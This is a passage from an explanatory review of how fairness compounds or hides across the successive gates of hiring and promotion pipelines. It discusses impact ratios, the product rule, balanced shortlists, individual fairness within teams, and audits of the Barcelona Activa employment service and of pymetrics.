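| All members to Level 1 or above | 66% | 70% | 0.94 |
| Level 1 to Level 2 or above | 20% | 33% | 0.60 |
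| Level 2 to Level 3 | 23% | 35% | 0.66 |

The last ratio is especially rough because the shares it uses, 3% of women and 8% of men, are small and rounded. But the main loss clearly comes after Level 1.

Women had published more than men at each rank. In the more conservative comparison, which groups people by the highest rank they reached, women had 0.58 more publications than men in the year before promotion to Level 1 and 1.20 more before promotion to Level 2. A higher standard for women would produce this gap, but a few very productive women could also raise the average. Stronger evidence is that, around the time they reached Level 1, women who never went further had published more than men who later reached Level 2.

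If publications alone decided promotion, women at Level 1 would have advanced more often than men. Instead, they advanced about 0.6 times as often, so the disparity between equally productive researchers was probably larger than the raw ratio suggests.

There are several reasons for caution. The number of women grew during the period, so more of them may have joined too recently to reach Level 2 by 2011. The rates also cover all members, not just those who applied for promotion, so some of the gap could arise before any committee made a decision. Committees consider teaching, leadership and international reputation as well as publications, particularly at the higher ranks. Women's lead in publications came from medicine, biotechnology and agriculture, and engineering. In the other two areas, where 48% of the women worked, women published about as much as men or less.

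Lanahan and colleagues also examined who could have judged the applications. Women's lead in publications was largest in fields where no woman held Level 3, the rank that normally supplies the system's reviewers, and had effectively disappeared where women made up about 10% of that rank. The researchers suggest that a few female reviewers may be enough to reduce the gap, but they had no records of the actual committees. Women's shares of Level 3 and of applicants both rose over time, so other changes could explain the pattern. The eight members they interviewed did not think the evaluation criteria differed by gender.

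### Why balanced shortlists lose their effect

A gate that sets a lower bar for one group has the opposite effect. The people it passes from that group are weaker on average, at least by the gate's own measure, so a fair later gate may pass fewer of them. The balanced shortlists that Parasurama and Ipeirotis studied are an example, because the algorithm has to use a lower cut-off for women when fewer of them apply.

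In their model, the effect on hiring depends on θ, the correlation between the algorithm's scores and the hiring manager's.

In the earlier example, 700 men and 300 women applied, and the algorithm shortlisted 100 of each. That example covered only the extreme values of θ. The 20 hires split evenly when θ is 0, and 14 to 6 in men's favour when θ is 1. If the scores follow bell curves, the shortlisted men average 1.58 standard deviations above the typical applicant on the algorithm's score, and the shortlisted women average 1.09. When θ is 0.5, half of this difference carries over to the manager's scores, and the manager hires about 12.2 men and 7.8 women on average.

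The manager's gate then has an impact ratio of 0.64, which fails the four-fifths rule, even though the manager applies the same standard to everyone. Parasurama and Ipeirotis prove that women's share of hires always falls as θ rises, and warn that firms may wrongly blame managers for the disparity. Women's share also falls if the algorithm predicts the manager's judgement less accurately for women than for men, so equal accuracy in predicting job performance is not enough to prevent this.

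To test the theory on applications to eight technology firms, the researchers had to estimate θ, but the firms' records contained only yes/no decisions. They therefore trained one language model to predict screening decisions from résumés and job descriptions, and another to predict managers' decisions at the first interview. Managers had judged only the applicants who passed the screen, so the researchers corrected for this by giving more weight to those who passed but resembled applicants who were usually rejected.

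The table shows the estimated effect of a balanced shortlist on several types of job where women were a minority of applicants. "Finalists" are people who passed the first interview. Since the shortlist is half women, the impact ratio at the manager's gate is the number of female finalists divided by the number of male finalists.

| Type of job | Agreement (θ) | Women among applicants | Women among finalists | Ratio at manager's gate |
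|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and accounting | 0.49 | 35% | 45% | 0.82 |
| Engineering and technical | 0.45 | 23% | 36% | 0.56 |
| Human resources | 0.40 | 41% | 46% | 0.85 |
| Legal and public relations | 0.35 | 35% | 44% | 0.79 |
| All jobs | 0.43 | 31% | 41% | 0.69 |

The shortlist still raises women's share of finalists from 31% to 41%. Engineering loses the most at the manager's gate, probably because it has the fewest female applicants and so needs the lowest cut-off for them.

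These averages don't show the role of agreement as clearly as the theory does. Finance and legal jobs start with the same share of women and end with almost the same share, although agreement (θ) is much higher in finance. In a regression across 254 job postings, women's share of finalists did fall as agreement rose, but the relationship levelled off where agreement was already high.

The shares in the table also assume that the model is correct, because Parasurama and Ipeirotis calculated them by putting each posting's estimated values into it. Both sets of predicted scores came from résumés, but a real manager also learns from the interview, so actual agreement may be lower than 0.43. If it is, balanced shortlists would work better than these figures suggest.

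Parasurama and Ipeirotis propose a "complementary" algorithm that also shortlists equal numbers of women and men, but chooses them so that the manager's predicted scores for the two groups are as similar as possible. In simulations of seven screening algorithms, this one produced the highest share of women among hires, with little loss of quality. The quality scores were synthetic because the records did not include job performance.

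Theory gives a reason to expect little loss, because two equally accurate judges who make different mistakes provide more information together than two who agree. A firm that trains its screening software to imitate its managers gives up this advantage. But many managers want software that imitates them, so they may resist a tool designed to produce different assessments from theirs.

The complementary algorithm could also make a biased manager harder to detect. If a manager underrates women, women with the same predicted scores as men must be better than those men. The manager would then pass both groups at similar rates, as the biased second gate did in the worked example, where the ratio was 1.01. An employer using the algorithm would need another way to test the manager's judgement.

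### Finding an undistorted measure of quality

An auditor can tell these cases apart only with a measure of quality that earlier bias has not distorted. In the worked example, the auditor could then calculate how often the biased second gate would pass B's survivors if they had the same mix of abilities as A's:

(400/700 × 40%) + (300/700 × 8%) = 26.3%

The gate passes 32.9% of A's survivors, so the adjusted ratio is 0.80, which correctly reveals the bias.

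A distorted measure can hide the bias again. Suppose the auditor relies on ratings from an assessor who wrongly marks a fifth of B's strong survivors as ordinary. The 172 people from B rated "ordinary" now include 72 strong ones, so 21% of them pass the second gate, compared with 10% of the people from A with the same rating. This raises the adjusted ratio to 0.97, which makes the gate look fair.

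One solution is to measure quality before the gate can affect it. Cameron and Heckman used an aptitude test that the young men took at 15 to 18, before any of them had entered college. The test can help show whether equally able students were equally likely to enter, but not whether students had the same opportunity to develop their abilities. White students averaged 72 on the test, Hispanic students 54 and Black students 46, and Cameron and Heckman argue that long-term differences in family circumstances account for most of the gap in college attendance.

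Job performance is also an imperfect measure, because an employer observes it only for people who passed every gate, and a supervisor's ratings may be biased. Publication counts have a similar weakness if women have less access to funding or more administrative work. A biased measure can still be useful when the direction of its error is known. In the example, underrating B's candidates moved the ratio towards 1 and made the bias look smaller. If women in Mexico published more despite having fewer opportunities, correcting for that difference would make the disparity in promotion look larger.

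Statistical methods can't replace this information. *Values and limitations of statistical models*, a 2011 article on school transitions, concludes that every statistical solution requires either more data or more assumptions. The weighting that Parasurama and Ipeirotis used, for example, works only if some applicants who resemble the rejected ones got through. Human recruiters are usually inconsistent enough for this to happen. Software with a fixed cut-off rejects everyone below it, so the auditor can't examine later decisions about such applicants unless the employer deliberately forwards some of them.

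## Why fair gates can form an unfair system

If every stage has an impact ratio of exactly 1, then by the product rule the whole pipeline also has a ratio of 1. Fair gates can therefore form an unfair system only if the small gaps that each gate's test tolerates accumulate, or if "fair" means something other than equal pass rates. For example, an auditor may check that similar people on the same team or shortlist get similar treatment, but not compare people across teams or shortlists. Software may also combine several scores into one ranking, in which case nobody passes or fails on the separate scores and there are no pass rates to multiply.

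### Equal treatment within a team

Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, study a company that hires a team and later promotes its best performer. Their *two-stage cohort pipeline* works as follows:

1. The company lists the teams, or cohorts, that it would accept.
2. A selection procedure picks one of these teams at random, though some teams may be likelier than others.
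3. A scoring function gives each member of the chosen team a score between 0 and 1, such as a chance of promotion. The score may depend on who else is on the team.

D(u,v) measures how much two people, u and v, differ for the purposes of the job, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1. The first gate is fair if any two people's chances of selection differ by at most D(u,v). The second is fair if the scores of any two members of the same team differ by at most D(u,v).

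Suppose the company divides 100 equally qualified applicants into ten fixed teams and hires one team at random, so everyone has a 10% chance. It then promotes every member if it hired team 7, and nobody otherwise. Both gates are perfectly fair by these definitions. But members of team 7 are certain to be promoted if hired, while equally qualified members of team 6 have no chance. Dwork and colleagues use a similar partition to prove that two fair gates can produce arbitrarily unfair results.

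Ordinary promotion rules can have a similar but milder effect. In another of their examples, each team of five gets one promotion on average, and the company favours the most qualified members as much as fairness within the team allows.

| Team 1 | Qualification | Chance of promotion | Team 2 | Qualification | Chance of promotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.8 | 35% | Frank | 0.8 | 57% |
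| Eve | 0.8 | 35% | George | 0.6 | 36% |
| Bob | 0.7 | 25% | Julia | 0.3 | 7% |
| Charlie | 0.5 | 5% | Ivan | 0.2 | 0% |
| Dan | 0.2 | 0% | Harriet | 0.1 | 0% |

Frank and Alice are equally qualified, but Alice has stronger colleagues. George has a better chance than Bob despite being less qualified.

This becomes a problem between groups when group membership affects who works with whom. A company might put its most promising minority hires on one team so that they can support each other, and spread its most promising majority hires across the other teams. The minority hires then compete with each other for promotion. Separating them avoids this, but puts them at a disadvantage if bonuses depend on the whole team's performance, because each of them now has weaker colleagues. Dwork and colleagues note that it would be hard to tell whether a company had chosen either policy in good faith.

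A malicious company could place minority members beside stronger colleagues. Suppose there are ten minority and ten majority applicants, and each group has qualification scores of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. The company pairs each minority applicant with a majority applicant who scores 0.1 higher, except for the top minority applicant, who is paired with the weakest majority applicant because no one scores higher. The company then hires one pair at random and promotes one of the two.

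| Promotion rule | Average chance once hired, minority | Average chance once hired, majority | Impact ratio | Chance for someone rated 0.9, minority and majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the stronger person | 10% | 90% | 0.11 | 0% and 100% |
| Lottery, with chances differing by as much as qualifications | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 45% and 55% |

Under the strict rule, an auditor who examined one team at a time would find only that the stronger person had won. Combining the results of many rounds would reveal the disparity. The strict rule also violates the definition of fairness within a team, because a difference of 0.1 in qualifications decides who wins.

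The lottery satisfies that definition, and every impact ratio is now 1. But at eight of the ten levels of qualification, a minority applicant still has a lower chance than an equally qualified majority applicant. The averages don't show these gaps because the best minority applicant's 95% chance and the weakest majority applicant's 5% chance offset them.

These results depend on a later gate that judges people against whoever else got through. Real hiring often works this way. A manager chooses the best person on a shortlist, and software may rank applicants in weekly batches. The results also assume that everyone agrees on the measure D(u,v), which is harder to satisfy. Employers have no such measure, so an auditor can look for this kind of unfairness but can't easily prove that it is absent.

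### Chances before and after an offer

Whether a pipeline is individually fair also depends on the stage from which the auditor measures candidates' chances. Suppose two candidates differ by 0.1, each has a 10% chance of a job, and the company never hires both. Each job offer states the chance of promotion after a year, which would be 100% for one candidate and 0% for the other. Measured from the application, their chances of promotion are 10% and 0%, which is fair because the difference of 0.1 is no larger than the difference between the candidates. Measured from the offer, the difference is 1, which is unfair.

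If p is the chance of selection and f the chance of promotion once selected, the two requirements for these candidates are

unconditional: p × |f(u) − f(v)| ≤ D(u,v)

conditional: |f(u) − f(v)| ≤ D(u,v)

The more selective the first gate, the weaker the unconditional requirement becomes. Choosing between the conditional and unconditional requirements resembles choosing between stage and end-to-end ratios. Dwork and colleagues suggest the conditional requirement for promotions and bonuses long after hiring, and the unconditional one when only the final result matters, as when interviews immediately follow a résumé screen.

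Equal average chances can hide another difference between equally qualified candidates. One candidate's offer might always carry a 70% chance of promotion, while the other's carries a 100% chance seven times in ten and a 0% chance otherwise. Only the second candidate knows before accepting whether they will be promoted. Dwork and colleagues therefore also compare the full range of scores each person might get.

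### What a robust first gate requires

The company could test the whole pipeline as one unit, but it would have to redesign the pipeline whenever it changed its promotion or bonus policy. Dwork and colleagues instead look for a *robust* first gate, one that keeps the pipeline fair under every later scoring function in a stated family.

To find one, they consider every team that either of two people might join and group these placements into clusters that every permitted scoring function must treat similarly. The first gate is robust if similar people have similar chances of landing in each cluster. This means similar people need similar chances of joining each kind of team, not just equal chances of being hired.

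How much this restricts the company depends on the later gate:

- If scores ignore the rest of the team, any individually fair selection is robust.
- If replacing one person with a similar person barely changes the scores, the company has to make both versions of the team about equally likely. It can do this by giving similar applicants similar weights, tossing a weighted coin for each, and drawing the team at random from those who win. If too few win, it starts again.
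- If scores depend only on how many people of each quality level are on the team, the company can fix those numbers within limits and use any individually fair selection within each level.

The pairs in the example above fail this requirement because a minority applicant rated 0.5 always works with someone rated 0.6, while a majority applicant rated 0.5 always works with someone rated 0.4.

The guarantee holds only if the later gate stays within the stated family of policies. The company may adopt a new bonus policy, but not because it dislikes the person who would get the largest bonus under the old one. The theorem also uses the same measure of similarity at both gates, but a company may hire for technical skill and promote for management skill. Most screening software also doesn't use lotteries, and a fixed cut-off that passes a score of 0.80 and rejects 0.79 already violates individual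 fairness at the first gate.

### Fairness at every gate or only at the end

In *The Price of Local Fairness in Multistage Selection*, Emelianov, Arvanitakis and colleagues (2019) ask how much an employer loses by ensuring fairness between groups at every gate instead of only at the end. They define fairness as either equal pass rates or equal opportunity.

In their model, the employer learns more about the candidates at each gate and can pass only a limited share of them. It knows how likely a candidate is to be good, given their characteristics, and it tries to maximise *precision*, the share of those finally selected who are good. The *price of local fairness* is the best precision possible when fairness is required only at the end, divided by the best precision possible when it is required at every gate.

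For example, suppose 30 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women are good candidates. The screen can pass 100 people in total, and the employer will hire 30 men and 30 women. Résumés show exactly which men are good but give no information about which women are. A later test identifies good candidates perfectly.

| Equal pass rates required | Men passing the screen | Women passing the screen | Good men hired | Good women hired | Precision |
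|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At both gates | 50 | 50 | 30 | 15 | 75% |
| Only at the end | 30 | 70 | 30 | 21 | 85% |

The price of local fairness is 85/75, or 1.13. Requiring equal pass rates at the screen gives 20 test places to men whom the employer already knows it won't hire. Women lose too, because fewer of them take the test and six fewer good women get jobs.

If the employer finally selects a share α of all candidates, and a share q are good, then

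1 ≤ price of local fairness ≤ min(1/α, 1/q)

The upper limit comes from comparing the best possible selection with a random one. Random selection is fair at every gate and has a precision of q. No selection can have a precision above 1, or above q/α, because the number of good candidates is limited. Dividing these limits by q gives the bound. In the example, α and q are both 0.3, so the price could not exceed 3.33.

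Emelianov and colleagues measured the price on three public datasets about income, reoffending and credit, which they artificially divided into two gates. The price reached 1.6 in some cases. They describe this as a 60% loss of precision, but dividing precision by 1.6 reduces it by 37.5%. However, when fairness was required only at the end, the groups' pass rates at the first gate sometimes differed by as much as 60 percentage points.

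Usually only one of these problems was large. If the employer could use group membership from the start, requiring fairness at every gate reduced selection quality only slightly, but without that requirement the first gate could be very unequal. If group membership became available only at the second gate, the first gate was more equal, but requiring fairness at every gate reduced selection quality more. Emelianov and colleagues therefore suggest that anyone who wants fair intermediate gates should either require fairness at the first gate or hide group membership there.

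The model assumes that the employer has perfect, unbiased knowledge of how characteristics relate to quality, which real employers lack, especially for the kinds of people they usually reject. If the résumé data understate women's quality, a selection that seems to maximise precision may repeat the error. The model also assumes that the first gate has no value of its own, although an interview may give a candidate useful experience.

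Blum and colleagues, whose example of two offsetting tests appeared earlier, consider an employer that has to keep its existing tests and can change only the chance that someone advances after a given result. The employer seeks equal opportunity over the whole process, with either the highest possible precision or the best combination of precision and *recall*, the share of qualified people who get through.

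Suppose qualified people in group A pass two tests with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, so 72% pass both. For group B the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.75, so 60% pass both. The employer could raise B's rate to 72% by advancing 60% of the people from B who pass the first test but fail the second. Or it could lower A's rate to 60% by rejecting one in six of the people from A who pass both. Raising B's rate this way also lets through some unqualified people. Lowering A's rate avoids this but rejects qualified people, which reduces recall. An employer that cares only about precision may therefore prefer to make the process worse for A, while one that also cares about recall has a reason not to.

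These calculations require the pass rates of qualified people in each group. Like the earlier example, they assume that the tests are independent, which is unlikely if two tools score the same résumé.

### Constraints on a whole search

Some employers interview one person at a time and stop once they have found someone good enough. Aminian, Manshadi and Niazadeh (2025), in *Markovian Search with Ex-Ante Constraints*, show how to add fairness constraints to such a search. They begin with a 1979 model by the economist Martin Weitzman, in which an employer doesn't know a candidate's value v until it pays for an interview at cost c. The best strategy gives each candidate an index σ that satisfies

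E[max(v − σ, 0)] = c

where E means the expected value. If an interview costs 1 and the candidate has a 50% chance of being worth 20 and is otherwise worth nothing, then 0.5 × (20 − σ) = 1, so σ is 18. The employer interviews people from the highest index down, and stops when someone it has already interviewed is worth more than the next index.

Aminian and colleagues prove that the employer can still use indices if it wants to hire equal numbers from two groups on average. The employer adds a fixed amount to the value of everyone in one group, subtracts the same amount from the value of everyone in the other, and randomises between two ways of breaking ties so that the constraint holds exactly. The order within each group stays the same.

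If the constraint applies to interviews instead of hires, the employer adjusts the interview costs, which can change the order of candidates within a group. Suppose a second candidate from the same group has a 10% chance of being worth 27, which gives an index of 17. If the interview cost falls from 1 to 0.5 for both candidates, the first candidate's index becomes 19 and the second's becomes 22, so the second candidate moves ahead despite being less certain.

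A more general version of the algorithm handles several rounds of screening and several constraints at once, such as a minimum share of final hires from one group and equal numbers of men and women in phone interviews. It gets as close to the best possible result as the employer wants, but may miss each constraint by a similarly small margin.

Aminian and colleagues also simulated single-round searches for 20 hires among 60 candidates. The two groups had equal true ability on average, but interviews showed only 70% of one group's ability. Without a constraint, the employer hired about ten more people from the favoured group. Requiring equal numbers from each group reduced the apparent value of the search by less than 6% and increased its value when measured by true ability. This increase was expected because the simulation assumed equally able groups and biased interviews. When the bias was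 severe, the constraint could leave jobs unfilled, and a lower quota worked better.

The constraints hold only on average, so an employer that hired ten men in one round and ten women in the next would satisfy them. This may suit a company that hires engineers all year, but not one choosing a chief executive. The employer also has to know each candidate's range of possible values in advance, and must learn nothing about one candidate's value from interviewing another. In practice, interviewers often learn what to expect from candidates as they go.

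### Many scores in one ranking

Recommender systems, which choose which jobs, books or videos a person sees, often combine the predictions of several models. *Practical Compositional Fairness* (Wang, Thain and colleagues, 2021, first circulated in 2019) gives an example with four books. One model predicts the chance of a click, and another predicts the rating after a click. The system ranks the books by the product of the two predictions.

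| | Non-white author 1 | Non-white author 2 | White author 1 | White author 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Predicted rating | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Product | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Each group has one book in the top two when the system ranks by either prediction alone, but both white authors come first when it ranks by the product. Multiplication penalises books that do well on one prediction and badly on the other. If the system added the predictions instead, all four books would tie at 0.5.

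Wang and colleagues prove that fairness in each component carries over to the product under certain conditions. One version requires the logarithms of the scores, and their sums, to be symmetrically distributed within each group. If the groups then have the same median on each component, they also have the same median on the combined score. One simulation broke the symmetry condition by making one group's two scores move in opposite directions. Correcting both components then removed only about half of the gap in exposure.

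They also tested a large recommender system in use at the time. They took pairs of items from different groups, where the user had clicked one item, and counted how often the system ranked that item higher. The system ranked the clicked item higher 59% of the time when it came from one group and 74% when it came from the other, a gap of 15 points. Correcting any one of the three components in the recorded data left a gap of 7 to 13 points, while correcting all three left about 2. Retraining all the models with a fairness penalty left a gap of about 1 point.

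This is encouraging, but the components in that system mostly rose and fell together. A hiring system might combine scores for experience and test performance, which could move in opposite directions for people who recently changed careers. An employer would have to check whether the result holds for its own scores.

*From Models to Systems* (Hsu, DiCiccio and colleagues, 2024), a framework from researchers at LinkedIn and two universities, adds the step that chooses which items the models score. This retrieval step reduces millions of items to hundreds or thousands. Several models then predict outcomes such as clicks and applications, and the system ranks the items by a weighted sum of those predictions. The framework measures fairness to the people who view the recommendations, so for job advertisements it concerns the first gate applicants face.

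Accurate models can still serve one group worse if the weights used to combine their predictions reflect another group's preferences. Suppose one job has a 60% chance of a click and a 10% chance of an application, and another has a 30% chance of each. A system that weights clicks and applications equally scores the first job 0.7 and the second 0.6, so it shows the first. For users who value an application three times as much as a click, the second job is better, scoring 1.2 against 0.9. If these users are a minority, weights tuned to maximise average satisfaction will tend to favour the majority.

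Hsu and colleagues prove that if retrieval finds worse items for some users, later steps can't fully close the resulting gap, even with perfect predictions and ideal weights.

Hsu and colleagues looked for weights that improved both average satisfaction and equality between groups. They used Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to pick each new setting to try. On all four datasets they tested, this produced more equality than random search or maximising satisfaction alone, although on one of them average satisfaction was slightly lower than with random search. The differences in preferences were simulated, and the model treats each visit as independent. On a real job site, someone who gets poor recommendations may stop visiting and so disappear from the data used to tune the weights.

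## What audits of deployed hiring systems found

Most of the numbers so far came from invented examples, simulations and studies of careers, but two studies from 2026 used records of real applicants in deployed hiring systems. One follows candidates through several steps at Barcelona's employment service, and the other covers a single screening step that one vendor ran for 156 employers. Both found signs of unfairness in the detailed figures that did not appear in the overall ones.

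### Near parity in Barcelona

An employer sends a vacancy to Barcelona Activa, where one analyst handles it. The analyst turns the requirements into keywords and filters, searches a commercial platform called TalentClue, and picks a shortlist from the matching profiles. The employer then interviews candidates and decides whom to hire.

*Applied and Filtered* divides this process into seven stages but could not calculate a pass rate for every stage. Some stages, such as assigning an analyst, don't eliminate anyone. At others, the service kept no records, so nobody knows which keywords the analysts used or which profiles their searches left out. The search filters include sex and age, so an analyst could have excluded every woman from a search and there would be no record of it.

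The records list each candidate's status for a vacancy as registered, matched, shortlisted, hired or discarded. They contain about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022. Each entry pairs one candidate with one vacancy, so the same person may appear many times.

Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of the people hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. These shares give an impact ratio of about 0.93 for the whole pipeline. However, some kinds of job had larger gaps at shortlisting.

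| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

This is the reverse of system A, because the end result looked acceptable and hid gaps at one gate.

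There are two likely reasons. Part-time and low-paid jobs, where women did as well as men, diluted the gaps in other jobs. Some other step may also have favoured women, as the assessment in system B did. Analysts shortlisted men more often than women in both 2017 and 2022, so near parity among hires suggests that employers chose shortlisted women more often than shortlisted men. This could happen if the shortlisted women were stronger candidates, but the records don't show whether they were.

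The gap was much wider in some sectors. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of the candidates matched with a vacancy and 14.6% of those shortlisted, which gives an impact ratio of about 0.46. Women's share also fell significantly in industry and metallurgy, energy, and logistics and trading. It rose in healthcare, from 70.7% to 75.6%, and did not change significantly in the other 15 sectors.

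Pass rates also don't measure which jobs people are considered for, so women could pass every stage at the same rate as men and still end up in lower-paid jobs. The vacancies matched to women had an average minimum salary of €16,492, compared with €17,639 for men. Women had the lower average in 15 of 20 sectors, and the difference was significant in 12.

The gap between women's and men's shortlisting rates shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022. The overall rate also fell, from about 18% to 9%, and a gap in percentage points tends to shrink when both rates fall. Assuming equal numbers of women and men, the impact ratio rose from roughly 0.69 to 0.87, so the relative gap narrowed too. An auditor applying the four-fifths rule to shortlisting would have found adverse impact in 2017 and none in 2022, although the audit found no record of a deliberate change to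 the system.

### How much the Barcelona records can support

The audit's biggest limitation is that its data don't include candidates' skills or experience. It shows that analysts shortlisted women less often for full-time jobs, but it can't show whether the women they passed over were as suitable as the men they shortlisted.

Education is one possible explanation for women's lower shortlisting rate. Analysts shortlisted candidates with higher education about 40% less often than high school graduates, perhaps because many vacancies were for entry-level work. Women made up 58% to 62% of several of the more educated groups, but only 37% of people with a secondary certificate. Analysts who avoided overqualified candidates would therefore shortlist women less often, even if they ignored gender. The audit does not report separate shortlisting rates for women and men with the same education.

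The audit argues that candidates' own preferences can't explain the gap in full-time jobs, because analysts decide who is matched with which vacancy. But preferences may still explain some of the gap, since one of the audit's charts refers to the roles candidates "applied to", and analysts could reasonably consider the hours a candidate wanted.

About 24% of the records lack gender. Many records must also lack a salary, since the shortlisting rate for all men was 11.89%, higher than the rate for men in any of the three salary bands. The ratio of 0.786 therefore covers only some of the service's records.

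The audit also made many comparisons across sectors, salaries, contracts, ages, education and origin, so some would look significant by chance. The salary and contract results are less likely to be due to chance because their p-values were below 0.001. Even these results may be less certain than they look, because the tests treat each entry as a separate observation although one person can have many entries.

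Some of the other findings are much weaker:

- **Older people.** The data contain nobody aged 55 or over, although this group is 15.6% of the city's workforce. It would be surprising if an employment service had no older candidates in five years. The audit lists exclusion as one explanation, but also says that someone may have cut these records from the dataset, which seems more likely.
- **Non-binary candidates.** Analysts shortlisted 3.51% of them, a ratio of 0.295 compared with men. This is 10 of 285 entries, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. The audit adds that none were forwarded to employers, but even Spanish candidates were forwarded in only about 0.5% of entries, so zero out of 285 is not surprising.
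- **Candidates from outside the EU.** The audit gives the size of this group as 242 and its forwarding rate as 0.077%, which would be less than one person. At least one of the figures must be wrong or refer to something else.
- **Older women.** The ratio for women aged 46 to 55 was 0.77. The audit describes a gap that widens with age, but the ratios for the three younger groups were 0.94, 0.87 and 0.93.

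The near parity in hiring is uncertain. Barcelona Activa does not systematically collect outcomes from employers, and the audit does not report how complete the hiring records are. If employers were more likely to report some hires than others, the 49.8% figure could be wrong.

Gemma Galdón-Clavell, who wrote the audit, also has a commercial interest. She founded the auditing company Eticas, and the audit recommends continuous monitoring and independent audits. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes a product that Eticas developed to help employers comply with New York City's hiring law. This interest makes an independent check of the data more valuable, but it is no reason to dismiss the shortlisting counts.

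The most reliable finding is that women had lower shortlisting rates than men for full-time and better-paid jobs. The audit can't show whether TalentClue's search, the analysts' choices or differences between the candidates caused this gap.

### How pooling jobs hides disparity

The study of pymetrics shows on a larger scale how combining data from different jobs can hide a gap. Bommasani and colleagues analysed 4,197,168 applications from about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions. When they combined all positions, the impact ratios for Black, Asian and Hispanic applicants were all at least 0.90. The vendor's researchers had earlier combined the data in the same way and found no cause for concern.

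The results changed when Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately.

| Group | Ratio across all positions | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.90 | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Asian | 0.91 | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Hispanic | 0.97 | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 1.00 | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

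The correction is needed because, with several hundred positions tested, some would fail by chance. The researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged positions to 5%. The 10.6% refers to the 772 positions with enough applicants who reported their race, not to all 1,746.

Many of the flagged positions were popular. They received 26% of all applications from Black applicants, and 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. If Black applicants had been recommended for these positions at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 of their applications would have passed.

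Combining jobs can hide a gap in two ways. The simpler is that opposite gaps cancel out. Bommasani and colleagues imagine a system that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, yet recommends both at the same overall rate. The other can happen even when every job disadvantages the same group, as in this invented example:

| Job | White applicants | Passed | Black applicants | Passed | Impact ratio |
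|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less selective | 200 | 160 (80%) | 800 | 480 (60%) | 0.75 |
| More selective | 800 | 320 (40%) | 200 | 60 (30%) | 0.75 |
| Both together | 1,000 | 480 (48%) | 1,000 | 540 (54%) | 1.13 |

Black applicants have a lower pass rate for both jobs, but seem to have an advantage overall because most of them applied for the job that is easier to get.

Multiplication and selection hide disparities across successive gates, but pooling data from different jobs can hide them even at a single gate. Counting people at every gate doesn't solve this problem, because the product rule also holds for pooled data. If an employer pools its jobs before calculating the stage ratios, the ratios will still multiply to the correct end-to-end ratio for the pooled data, but that ratio will be misleading for each job.

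Testing jobs separately makes disparities harder to detect because each job has fewer applicants. Suppose 300 White and 30 Black people apply for a position, and half of the White applicants pass. The difference is statistically significant only if 9 or fewer of the Black applicants pass, a pass rate at most 0.60 times that of White applicants. Smaller but real gaps would go undetected at many positions.

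The method can also overstate disparity, because the researchers compared each group with whichever group did best at that position, and luck partly determines which group that is. By this measure, even White applicants had an average ratio of 0.96 across positions, compared with 0.84 for Black applicants.

The disparity also varied by occupation. After correction, 17% of the computing and mathematical positions tested had adverse impact against Black applicants, compared with 3% of sales positions. Gender alone made little difference, with 17 positions having adverse impact against women and one against men. The combination of race and gender mattered more. About half of the Black women in the analysis had applied to at least one position with adverse impact against Black women.

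These findings concern the software's recommendations, not hires. Following the vendor's advice, Bommasani and colleagues treated scores below 0.5 as rejections, but some employers divided the scores into three or five bands and may have used a different cutoff. Employers could also overrule the software, which the researchers consider unlikely given an average of 2,404 applications per position. However, they cite a study of smaller applicant pools in which recruiters shortlisted 18% to 31% of the people ranked in the bottom half.

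About 60% of applicants did not report their race, and the study had no measure of how well anyone would have done the job. The results are strong evidence of unequal recommendation rates, but they don't show whether a fairer model would have served the employers equally well. The study's independence is a strength. Pymetrics supplied the data and could ask the researchers to remove confidential information, but it could not block publication.

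### Rejection by every employer

Applying to more employers should reduce an applicant's risk of being rejected by all of them. If the employers' decisions are independent, that risk is the product of their rejection rates. At pymetrics' average rejection rate of 41.8%, it would be about 3% after four applications and 0.02% after ten.

The actual rates were much higher. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them, as were 4% of those who applied to ten. The researchers call being rejected from every position *systemic rejection*. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4% represents about 21 people, while the 10% represents more than 3,500. For every number of applications, the observed rate was also higher than the rate expected by chance, which the researchers calculated from each position's own rejection rate.

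Part of the explanation is that the gates shared information. Pymetrics stored the results of an applicant's games and reused them for any application in the next 330 days, so one poor performance could count against someone at many employers, much as a biased assessment carries forward inside one company. In addition, 42 models were used for positions at more than one employer, and an applicant would get the same score from the same model each time.

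However, good independent tests would also tend to reject the same people, because some applicants are weaker than others. To see what happens without a shared vendor, Bommasani and colleagues examined an earlier experiment by Kline and colleagues, who sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Rejections in that experiment closely matched the rate expected if employers decided independently.

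A difference between the two applicant pools weakens this comparison. Kline and colleagues designed their applications to be equally appealing, so employers had little reason to agree on who was weak. Real applicants differ much more, so some of the systemic rejection at pymetrics may reflect real differences in suitability. Nobody can tell how much without data on job performance.

The researchers then tested whether the rejected applicants could have succeeded elsewhere. They chose 1,000 applicants at random and asked pymetrics to run them through its other models, which is possible because the software gives the same result each time. They got usable results for 939 people and 495 models. Each person got a recommendation from at least 52 models, or about 11%.

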